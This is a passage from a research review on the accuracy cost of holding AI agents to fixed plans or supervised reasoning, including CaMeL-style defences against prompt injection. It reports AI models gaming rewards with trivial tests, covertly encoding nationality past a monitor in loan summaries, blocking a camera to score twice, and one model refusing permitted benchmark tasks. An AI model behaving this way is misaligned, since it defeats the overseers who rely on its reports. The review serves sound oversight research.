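Oota and colleagues found no consistent price for forbidding replanning. Other studies found large ones, but they measured different things.

*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent with separate planner and executor models. In one example, a user asks the agent to follow the top contributor to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The first plan can't name that person, so it only tells the executor to open the list of contributors, find the top one and follow them. The planner writes a new plan after every step, and includes the name once the executor has opened the list. A plan that is never updated can also fail in simpler ways, for example when a search returns nothing and the executor carries on as if it had found something.

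On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, replanning raised the system's success rate by 10.31 points over a static plan that the executor could interpret with some freedom. The gain over a plan enforced by software might be larger if an executor with no freedom handles surprises badly. The new plans also served as the agent's memory, since each one carried forward what the agent had learned, such as the contributor's name. Part of the gain may come from these better notes, and could remain if the agent were allowed to update its notes but not change the steps.

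Training probably explains some of the contrast with Oota and colleagues, where replanning changed success on WebArena by +1.7, −4.9 and +7.4 points for the three models. Erdogan and colleagues trained their planner on plans that another model had reconstructed from successful runs. When that model wrote plans without seeing such runs, the plans often did not match how the websites worked. An untrained model using the planner and executor design solved 14.21% of the tasks, compared with 9.85% without it, so the design added little before the planner was trained. To get the full benefit, an approver would also have to accept a new plan after every step, which amounts to supervising each action.

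The largest gap comes from *AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a robot arm preparing dumplings in four stages, with the wrapper-alignment step set to fail at random 30% of the time. A plan made once and carried out in order succeeded in 70 of 100 trials. A planner that the system consulted after every step succeeded in all 100.

The 70% success rate is unsurprising, because if a step fails 30% of the time and the plan cannot retry it, the task will succeed about 70% of the time. The planner was a fixed set of rules, not a language model, and it always knew which stages the robot had completed. The experiment shows how much performance drops when a plan cannot respond to an ordinary failure, but not whether a language model would replan well.

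Further experiments in the same paper show that most of the gap can be closed without replanning. Across three tasks, the full system succeeded on every trial, while a fixed sequence with no retries succeeded on 67.7%. A fixed structure that could repeat a failed step up to three times reached 92.7%, recovering 25 of the missing 32 points. When Qin and colleagues removed only replanning from the full system and kept its retries and recovery actions, success fell by 5.7 points.

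An approver can accept "try this step up to three times" in advance, along with a standard recovery action. But the simulated failures were independent, so a second attempt had a fresh chance of success. Retrying may well work for a robot whose grip slipped, but a program that keeps looking for a file in the wrong folder needs a new plan.

### Succeeding after a rejected step

Success under a plan can also hide how much an agent depends on being free to correct itself. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied agents that complete tasks by calling software functions, and checked whether each call was valid when the agent made it. A call is invalid if, for example, the function doesn't exist, an argument has the wrong form, or a record it refers to is missing. In one example, an agent tries to delete a contact using a phone number instead of the internal identifier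 the system expects. The system rejects the call, so the agent looks up the identifier and deletes the contact. A benchmark that scores only the end result counts this as a success despite the rejected call.

In one setting, Llama-4 Maverick attempted 200 multi-turn tasks with a plan that nobody had checked. It succeeded on 148 of them but made at least one invalid call in 138 of those successes. If a program had stopped each run at the first rejected call, only 10 runs would have succeeded, and the success rate would have fallen from 74% to 5%.

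That calculation overstates how much enforcement would hurt performance, because a sensible program would let the executor repeat or repair a call within the current step. The setting is also the most extreme in the study. With GPT-5.4 on the same tasks, about half of the successes came after an invalid call. The executor was a ReAct loop that received the plan as a strong instruction but could depart from it, so nothing enforced the plan. An agent can also follow the plan and still make an invalid call by filling in the wrong argument. The figures do show that these agents benefited greatly from being free to recover from invalid calls, and that an enforced plan needs to preserve that freedom within each step.

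With the unchecked plan, Llama-4 Maverick succeeded on 74% of the tasks, compared with 27% under free execution, but the share of its runs with no invalid call fell from 37% to 5%. Rezaeian and colleagues then added a check before execution. A second model call examined the plan for missing functions, wrong arguments and unmet conditions, and returned it for correction up to five times. The share of runs with no invalid call rose to 88%, and success rose to 79%. With GPT-5.4, the check raised the share of runs with no invalid call from 47% to 94%, while success stayed at 94%.

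This checker resembles an approver who checks whether the steps can be carried out rather than whether the plan looks sensible. Its benefit did not extend to every setting. On 200 tasks in ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which the agent talks with a simulated user and changes stored data, the check again almost doubled the share of clean runs with GPT-5.4. But the success rate was 63% with the check and 69% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

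On 164 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, checking the plan brought no consistent advantage. GPT-5.4 made the fewest invalid calls under free execution, with 95% of its runs clean. In a separate comparison on these tasks, the strongest checker raised the share of clean runs by 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and added about 40,700 tokens and three minutes. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest, as an explanation still to be tested, that plans go out of date during a conversation because the customer's replies and the changing records keep altering the task. If so, checking a plan before execution would work best when the planner already has most of the information the executor will need.

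## What does it cost to fix the plan before the agent sees any data?

In most of the systems described so far, a ban on replanning was one of several settings, but some security researchers build agents around it. A language model choosing its next action may obey text that looks like an instruction in a web page, email or file. These researchers therefore have a model write the whole plan from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything from outside, and a program then carries out the plan. Nothing the agent reads later can add a step, even one that would help.

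### A plan with one branch

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the best-known system of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. A planner model receives the user's request and writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. If a step requires understanding outside text, such as finding a date in an email, a second model reads the text and returns a value to the program. This model has no tools, and the planner sees neither the text nor the value.

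Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, print a plan that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for a user who wanted to send two people feedback on their websites. One of them, Dora, first needed an invitation to Slack, a workplace chat service. In outline, her part of the plan is:

```
page = read_page("www.dora-website.com")
feedback = "I was impressed by the design of your site."
found = extract(page, "an email address")
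if found.enough_info:
    invite_to_slack("Dora", found.email)
    send_message("Dora", feedback)
else:
    report("No email address on Dora's website.")
```

The page's contents determine which of the two branches runs but cannot add a third. If Dora's address were on a separate contact page, an executor free to change its plan could follow the link, but this program would report failure.

The planner also wrote the praise for the site's design before the agent had loaded the site. It could have had the second model write the feedback after reading the page, so the fault is in this planner, not the method. Peters-Gill and colleagues still describe the task as completed, so a success rate can miss some of the quality lost by planning in advance.

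### Tasks that a program can and cannot cover

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) divides web tasks into three categories:

- *Safe* tasks need no language model once the program is running.
- *Safe with Influence* tasks have steps that the planner can fix in advance, but a model must interpret some text along the way. The Slack task is of this kind.
- *Replan-Needed* tasks take their steps from the outside text itself, as when a user asks an agent to read incoming emails and do everything they request.

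A program written in advance can handle every task except Replan-Needed ones, so *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) recommends writing the program first whenever the user's request is enough to determine the steps.

How much a fixed plan lowers performance therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of the 97 require planning during the run. A typical task is to pay the bill in a named file, so the planner can list both steps, reading the file and sending the money, before the agent opens the file. By this count, a planner that foresaw everything foreseeable would fail at most 6 tasks because its plan was fixed, which would lower its success rate by about 6 percentage points.

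Li and colleagues then built a benchmark of 60 tasks that require planning during the run. CaMeL solved none with any of the four models in the main comparison. Free execution solved 60.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.5, 53.3% with GPT-4o, 51.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10.0% with Llama 3.3 70B. The zeros follow almost directly from the choice of tasks, so they show the worst-case performance loss, not a typical one. DRIFT, which also starts from a plan but can adjust its limits during the run, solved 30.0% to 36.7% with the three commercial models.

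### Losses on AgentDojo were larger than 6 points

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the performance cost of CaMeL in its original AgentDojo evaluation as comparatively modest. Later tests by other researchers found larger losses. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL solved 29 of the 97 tasks, while a rival defence that keeps the step-by-step loop solved 59. The 31-point gap does not measure the performance cost of holding an agent to a plan, because the rival defence also restricts the agent. Adapting CaMeL's code may also have lowered its score.

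Peters-Gill and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison by running the same models on the same tasks under free execution and under fixed plans. They switched off CaMeL's other safeguard, rules about which data may go where, so the losses come from the plans alone. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under a coordinating agent, which barely changed success under free execution. They also used AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, after removing 29 tasks that were impossible as written.

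They tested two versions of the fixed plan. In the looser version, each agent fixes its own plan, but the coordinator's message to it may contain text that another agent has read. In the strict version, the interpreter keeps such text out of the message, so no planner sees outside data. The table shows success rates without hidden instructions, and the adherence cost of the strict version.

| Benchmark | Model | Free execution | Looser fixed plan | Strict fixed plan | Adherence cost (strict) |
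|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, divided | Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | +16.5 |
| AgentDojo, divided | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | +20.6 |
| AgentDojo, divided | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | +53.7 |
| AgentDojo, divided | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | +49.5 |
| AgentDojo, divided | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | +20.6 |
| AssetOpsBench | Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | +20.5 |
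| AssetOpsBench | GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | +8.0 |
| AssetOpsBench | GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | +33.0 |
| AssetOpsBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | +25.0 |
| AssetOpsBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | +37.5 |

Most of these rates have a margin of error of 6 to 10 points. Fable 5 also refused many of the AgentDojo tasks, perhaps because it associated them with security tests. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it solved 91.1% under free execution and 84.4% under either kind of fixed plan.

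The fixed plan lowered performance in every row, and on AgentDojo by far more than 6 points. If Li and colleagues' count also holds for the divided version, most of the loss comes from tasks that a better planner could have planned in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most failures to agents committing to a plan before seeing the data. Often the need for an extra step became clear only after a tool had replied, and the planner had not written a branch for that case.

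The planner also has to write code that handles tool replies it has never seen, whereas a free executor can look at a reply and work out its format. CaMeL needed a full description of every tool's reply format to reach reasonable success rates. These descriptions have to be written only once for each set of tools.

Some plans also kept running with the wrong data. On AssetOpsBench, an agent that could not find records for the requested machine or dates sometimes returned records for similar ones. Because the coordinator's program was already fixed, it could use those records without detecting the substitution. A planner can guard against this by adding a check after each reply, but this makes the plan longer.

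### Why computer use needs longer plans

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The planner cannot see the screen, so it cannot tell what a click will do, whereas AgentDojo's tools have clear meanings, such as "send an email to this address".

One task is "Browse the natural products database". GPT-5's plan starts by having the second model, which can see the screen, describe it. The plan then branches depending on whether the screen shows an open website, a blank search page or the bare desktop. It also includes steps for dismissing a cookie notice, with four descriptions of the button in case the first ones don't match anything. On the actual website, the database is several clicks away under a list of drug categories, and the planner has no way to look up that route.

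Computer-use plans are much longer than AgentDojo plans, averaging 41.1 tool calls, 39.7 branches and 213 lines, compared with 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches for AgentDojo. In any given attempt, about half of the steps in a computer-use plan are fallbacks that don't run. Most branches in AgentDojo plans depend on values the program controls, such as a loop counter, while about nine in ten branches in computer-use plans depend on tool or model output during the run.

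Foerster and colleagues compared two sets of instructions for the planner on 60 tasks. With general instructions, the plans averaged 11.3 branches and solved 6.7% of the tasks on the first attempt. With instructions to observe the screen, verify a guess about it and only then act, the plans solved 41.7%. The researchers derived this method from plans that had succeeded on the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

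Foerster and colleagues mention that a person could inspect or approve such a plan before it runs, but reading 213 lines and 40 branches takes real effort. Routines such as closing a cookie notice recur in many plans, so an approver could perhaps accept them once and concentrate on the rest.

### What the 57% and 19% figures mean

Foerster and colleagues report that their system keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models and improves small open models by up to 19%. Both figures are relative and come from comparisons in which the fixed plan got more attempts than the free agent.

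The researchers tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Scripts check the results of 339 tasks, and the other 30 count as solved by default. The scores are *pass@k* rates, which count a task as solved if at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. They therefore assume a perfect judge of which attempt succeeded. The table gives the share of checkable tasks solved. Free execution scores 100% in the last three rows because those rows include only tasks that the free agent had solved.

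| Tasks | Model that reads the screen | Free, one attempt | Fixed plan, one attempt | Fixed plan, three attempts | Fixed plan, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 339 | UI-TARS | 17.7% | 15.0% | 22.7% | not reported |
| 60 that free UI-TARS solved | UI-TARS | 100% | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| 76 that free OpenCUA solved | OpenCUA | 100% | 28.9% | 48.7% | 63.2% |
| 109 that free Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 28.4% | 52.3% | 56.9% |

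The bottom-right figure, 57%, comes from the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved in one free attempt. The fixed plans solved 62 of these in up to five attempts and 31 in one. If the plans solved no other tasks in one attempt, the adherence cost over all 339 tasks would be 23 points, and any other successes would reduce it. Selecting tasks that the free agent had solved also works against the plans, since some of those successes were probably lucky and a second free attempt would not repeat them. On the other hand, the researchers stopped free runs after 15 steps, and Claude scored 37.7%, compared with its published OSWorld score of 58.1% with 50 steps.

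The 19% is the relative gain for UI-TARS, a small open model, which scored 29.0% with fixed plans and 24.4% with free execution, a difference of 4.6 points. Both rates include the 30 tasks that count by default. The fixed plans had three attempts, while the free agent had one. With one attempt each, the plans did slightly worse, with an adherence cost of 2.7 points on the checkable tasks. The plans also came from a much stronger model. In the worked example with invented numbers, a weak executor gained from a plan because the planner knew a course that the executor often missed, and the same effect may have offset most of the loss here.

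### The planner matters more than the model that reads the screen

Replacing the screen-reading model changed the success rate little. On the same 60 tasks, with five attempts, the plans solved 65.0% with UI-TARS, 66.7% with OpenCUA and 68.3% with Claude. Foerster and colleagues then kept UI-TARS and compared nine planners on 17 of the tasks UI-TARS had solved under free execution. The table gives the share solved within the stated number of attempts.

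| Planner | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 52.9% | 64.7% | 70.6% |
| Grok-4 | 29.4% | 41.2% | 47.1% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17.6% | 29.4% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.4% | 29.4% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5% | 23.5% | 23.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.5% | 29.4% | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.2% | 6.2% | 18.8% | 29.4% |
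| Kimi K2 | 11.8% | 17.6% | 17.6% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.5% |

A better planner narrows the gap because the planner alone has to know in advance how an application's menus work, guess what the screen might show, and write a fallback for each possibility. Foerster and colleagues report that the weaker planners left out fallbacks and lacked good strategies for complicated applications. They expect the gap to shrink as models reason better, though GPT-5.1 did no better than GPT-5 on the first attempt and much worse after that.

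Much of GPT-5's lead came from varying its plans between attempts. On the first attempt it solved 3 of the 17 tasks, while Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 5 each, but its later plans solved tasks that its first had missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the two Gemini models tended to write nearly the same plan each time, so extra attempts added little. With only 17 tasks, each one is worth about 6 percentage points, so the order of the middle group means little.

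Foerster and colleagues also tried a more flexible arrangement based on a system called Fides. The planner writes one step at a time and learns the answers to simple checks, such as whether a page has loaded, but never sees the screen. This arrangement solved 33.3% of the 60 UI-TARS tasks in one attempt and 66.7% in five, compared with 41.7% and 65.0% for the plan written in advance. It used about 30 times as many tokens as free execution, while the plan written in advance used about twice as many. Letting the planner choose each step during the run did not clearly improve results on these tasks, probably because the prewritten branches already used the same simple checks.

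## What do checked reasoning steps cost in accuracy?

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, its steps are lines of reasoning instead of clicks or tool calls. A supervisor can check each line, or reward it during training, much as an approver accepts the steps of a plan. This checking is looser than approving a plan in advance, because the supervisor usually sees the lines only after the model has written them.

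Checking steps can cost three different things:

- *Labels.* A person or a program has to judge the steps. A final answer needs one check, while a solution with ten steps needs ten.
- *Answer accuracy.* The model may get fewer answers right than a model trained on answers alone. This is the counterpart of adherence cost.
- *Unrecognised methods.* The model may never learn a good method if the supervisor can't tell that it is good. This cost is invisible on a benchmark of problems that people already know how to solve.

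### Similar answers, sounder reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared process-based and outcome-based training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For the outcome-based version, a model with 70 billion parameters wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it on the ones that ended in the right answer. For the process-based version, they trained the same model to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people.

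At test time each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. The researchers either took the most common answer or chose one with a *reward model*, a second model that scores solutions. People then read solutions with correct answers and marked any that contained a wrong step.

| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
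| Human-written steps | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on steps did not reduce accuracy here. The process-based models made slightly fewer mistakes in their answers and far fewer in their reasoning. The reasoning figures are noisy because the human raters often disagreed. The 19.8% reasoning error rate, for example, would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

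One problem is to find how many face masks a character uses in two days. A model trained only on final answers correctly calculated that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two. Because the answer, 12, is correct, this training rewards the whole solution, including the false statement.

Sounder steps also made it easier to tell when a model was likely to be wrong. When the best-scoring process-based setup declined the 30% of problems on which the reward model was least confident, its error rate fell about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7% on the remaining problems. The same rule reduced errors only about threefold for the model trained on final answers.

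Mathematics is probably a favourable case, because a wrong step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also rewards mostly right steps. Uesato and colleagues found a sign of this in the reward model they had trained only on final answers, whose scores agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. They expect the two kinds of feedback to diverge more in other fields, where a bad step can improve the result. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may receive higher satisfaction ratings.

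### Choosing among finished solutions

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, reported that step feedback improved accuracy on MATH, a harder set of problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers. A generator model then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The step-trained reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the answer-trained one and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

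OpenAI described this result as a negative alignment tax, but cautioned that it might not extend beyond mathematics. The gain comes from a reward model that is better at judging finished solutions. The generator wrote every solution freely, and the reward model never stopped it or made it change a step. With only one solution per problem, the reward model would have nothing to choose from and the gain would vanish, and the advantage did grow with the number of solutions. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses when a supervisor holds it to approved steps.

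The size of the gain is also uncertain because the two large reward models were trained on datasets that were not directly comparable. Some of the 5.8 points may come from differences in the data rather than the type of label.

Some early experiments come closer to enforcement. Uesato and colleagues had the reward model choose the best next step as the solution progressed, instead of ranking complete solutions. This raised the final-answer error slightly, by 1 to 2%, on a task where step feedback did not otherwise reduce accuracy. Choosing step by step can commit the model to a line of reasoning that looks good early but fails later, while ranking complete solutions can take into account how each one turned out.

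Good step-checkers can improve accuracy, so developers have a reason to want them apart from safety. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the relative gain from step-checking on MATH at about 8% and estimates that matching it would take roughly eight times as much pretraining computation. However, step-checkers may not generalize well. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that they typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

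### The price of labels

The main drawback in both studies was the extra labelling. Uesato and colleagues calculate that supervising a model with final answers takes one to four tokens (short pieces of text) per question, while supervising it with human-written solutions takes hundreds. They also needed people to mark 1,560 model solutions to train their reward model on individual steps. Labelling steps is harder outside school mathematics. A developer can score a computer-chip layout by measuring its power consumption and area, but judging each design step requires knowing how to design chips.

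Newer methods reduce the human labour. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one, Math-Shepherd, which scores a step by having a model continue from it many times and checking how often the continuations reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* takes step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose. Both methods need an answer or a formal proof that a machine can check.

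*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) examines whether step labels are necessary. It considers a developer who has complete attempts at a task, each with only a total score. The developer searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to those scores, then uses it to estimate the missing step rewards. Any learning method that expects step rewards can then use the completed data.

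Their main theorem limits the error this introduces. For any policy, the difference between its estimated value and its true value is, up to a constant, at most

H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R| / δ) / n )

where H is the number of steps, n the number of recorded attempts, |R| the number of candidate reward functions, and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the record covers what the new policy does. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to factors that are polynomial in the number of steps, and that any gap in experiments probably comes from the algorithms. Those factors can still be large. To keep this bound constant as H grows, n has to grow with the cube of H, so ten times as many steps could require a thousand times as many attempts.

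The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- The recorded attempts are independent, and one fixed policy produced them all.
- The set of candidates includes the true reward function.
- The total score is the sum of the step rewards.
- C is not too large. It is the greatest ratio, over all steps, between the new policy's probability of reaching a situation and taking an action there, and the old policy's probability of doing the same.

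Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, the old policy chose at random, and the new one always takes the first option. If earlier choices don't affect later situations, the new policy is at most twice as likely as the old one to take any particular action, so C is 2. The new policy is 1,024 times as likely to produce its whole ten-step sequence, but the theorem's guarantee depends on C rather than on this larger ratio.

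For a language model, though, the situation at each step is normally all the text so far. The situation at the last step therefore includes every earlier choice, and C rises to 1,024 as well. Learning from step rewards needs the same coverage, so the comparison between the two methods still holds, but both could need an enormous amount of data.

The assumption about the sum matters most to an approver. Under it, a step is good or bad only through its contribution to the total, so the face-mask solution earns full marks despite its absurd step. A person who marks that step as wrong adds information that the totals don't contain. The theorem therefore supports dropping step labels when the aim is only to get right answers, but it doesn't cover an approver who also cares how the model reaches them.

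### Splitting a question into separate parts

A supervisor gains little from checking reasoning steps that didn't affect the answer. Researchers call stated reasoning *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a stricter structure makes reasoning more faithful and how it affects accuracy.

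The researchers gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model. One question asks whether the bands LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members. With *chain of thought*, the model reasons step by step in one continuous text and then answers. With *factored decomposition*, it first splits the question into subquestions, such as how many members each band has. A program gives the model each subquestion in a fresh context, without the original question. The model can revise the remaining subquestions as answers come back, and it bases its final answer on the collected results. In an intermediate version, the model writes and answers the subquestions in one continuous text.

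The researchers also inserted mistakes into the reasoning to see whether the final answer changed, and added misleading cues to the input, such as a user's suggested answer.

| Method | Correct answers | Answers that changed after inserted mistakes | Change in accuracy with a misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no reasoning | 79.7% | not applicable | −10.5 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
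| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
| Subquestions answered separately | 81.8% | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

Answering the subquestions separately lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with chain of thought. The loss ranged from 3.4 to 5.3 points across the four question sets. On the elementary science questions, the model scored 85.7% with separate answers, below the 88.0% it scored without reasoning.

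Answering each subquestion in isolation lowers accuracy because a model that sees only "How many members does Guster have?" can't use helpful context from the original question. But it also can't be swayed by a user's wrong guess. Writing the subquestions in one text barely lowered accuracy and made the answers depend more on the stated steps, but it left the model more exposed to misleading cues than before.

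The program controlled how the parts fitted together, so this is a small enforced plan, and 4.2 points is a fair estimate of the accuracy this model loses by following it. The model chose its own subquestions, with the help of carefully prepared examples. The loss could be larger or smaller if an approver chose them. The gain in faithfulness is also incomplete, since two-thirds of the answers stayed the same after the researchers inserted mistakes, although some of those mistakes may not have mattered to the answer.

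### Training a model to write checkable solutions

A developer can also train a model to write reasoning that a checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first measured what happens without such training. They rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to grade-school problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. People hired to judge whether each solution was correct within 45 seconds made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

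Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller verifier. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then practises two roles, earning reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the "sneaky" role. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same tricks stop working.

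After several rounds, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could judge the untrained model's. But the prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did under training for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for training for correctness alone. This loss of about 20 points is much larger than the 4.2 points for separate subquestions, though the models and tasks differ.

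Some of the loss may come from the training method. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different prompts, and the helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round, possibly because practising wrong answers interfered with giving right ones. Verifier size also mattered. Solutions were hard to read both when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's training computation, which led to weak provers, and when it was as large as the prover, which led to strong ones. The method worked for sizes between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's.

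Kim and Lee found an even larger accuracy penalty in smaller models. They trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, on school mathematics and tested it on 1,024 problems. Training for correctness alone raised its accuracy from 9.6% to 57.0%, while their version of the prover-verifier method reached only 22.3%.

Kim and Lee then split the work between two models. A solver learns only to get answers right, and a translator rewrites each solution in a form that the verifier can check while keeping the solver's answer. The translator kept the answer in 99.8% of cases, and accuracy was 56.9%, so the loss in accuracy almost disappeared. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a similar separation. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

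The translator writes its version after the solver has finished, so a reader checks a justification of the answer rather than the steps the solver took to reach it. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, but it gives an approver no more control over the method. Kim and Lee also point out that their ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its checkable solution, which may account for part of the 35-point loss. If so, the loss could be smaller for models that reason at length before they answer.

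### Methods that the supervisor would not approve

The remaining cost arises when the model could find a method that its supervisor would reject or never think of. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method that accepts this cost deliberately. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows from it:

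ordinary credit = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with the supervisor's opinion:

MONA credit = reward now + approval

Approval is the supervisor's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its consequences. An agent can still learn to work towards a distant goal, but only by steps that look sensible to the supervisor at the time, so it gains nothing from setting up a trick whose benefit comes later.

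In one experiment, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests that were easy to pass. It earned high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. Under MONA, the agent earned less reward, but its code did better on the thorough tests, which measured what the developers cared about.

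In another experiment, the agent rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on each one from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, describing identical finances more negatively for one nationality than another. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality caught almost none of this. The MONA agent scored lower, at roughly the best level possible without using nationality, so its loss of accuracy came from obeying the rule.

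This works only if approval doesn't depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and based approval on its decision's score, the agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. Among the cheaper labels in mathematics, Math-Shepherd's depend on how continuations turn out, a kind of feedback that Farquhar and colleagues rule out for MONA. Lean's labels avoid the problem, at least where formal proof is possible, because they depend on whether a step is valid. A developer who saves money by deriving labels from outcomes may therefore lose the protection that step-by-step approval was meant to provide.

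None of these experiments could show how much a good but unfamiliar method is worth, because the researchers knew the intended solution in each case. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the potential loss with AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the top player Lee Sedol. Its "Move 37" in their second game looked like a mistake to experts but later proved brilliant. A supervisor who scored moves by how sensible they looked would have discouraged it. Trusting the outcome was safe in Go because winning is exactly defined. Where the measure of success is flawed, a baffling step may be a discovery or a way of exploiting the flaw, and the supervisor may not be able to tell which.

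MONA's developers think the method is probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommend trying better monitoring first. They also describe a compromise in which the agent receives credit for a limited number of later steps. In a simple grid game where an agent could block a camera to score twice, giving credit for more steps generally improved performance but also made the agent more likely to block the camera. When the approval signal was noisy, the agent needed credit for more steps to perform well, so a less reliable supervisor has to give up more control to get the same performance.

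## When does a supplied plan help, and can approvers tell?

In the worked example with invented numbers, a plan raised success when the planner knew an approach that the executor would often miss. Researchers have supplied agents with procedures, instructions and work rules, and the effects range from large gains to clear losses. An approver has to predict the effect before the work starts, and two experiments measured how well people do this.

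### Procedures that people curated

*SkillsBench* (2026) tests agents with and without *skills*, which are folders of written instructions for a type of task. A skill is a form of advisory plan, because the agent can read it and still work differently. The tasks cover fields such as cybersecurity, finance and office work, and a program checks the results. In one condition, people curate the skills. In another, the model writes its own skills in one session, then does the task in a fresh session that has the folder but not the reasoning behind it.

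*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, gives averages from an earlier version of this benchmark. *Skill∞* (2026) and *OpenSkill* (2026) each compare skills produced automatically by their own method with the human-curated ones. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with the same agent without skills.

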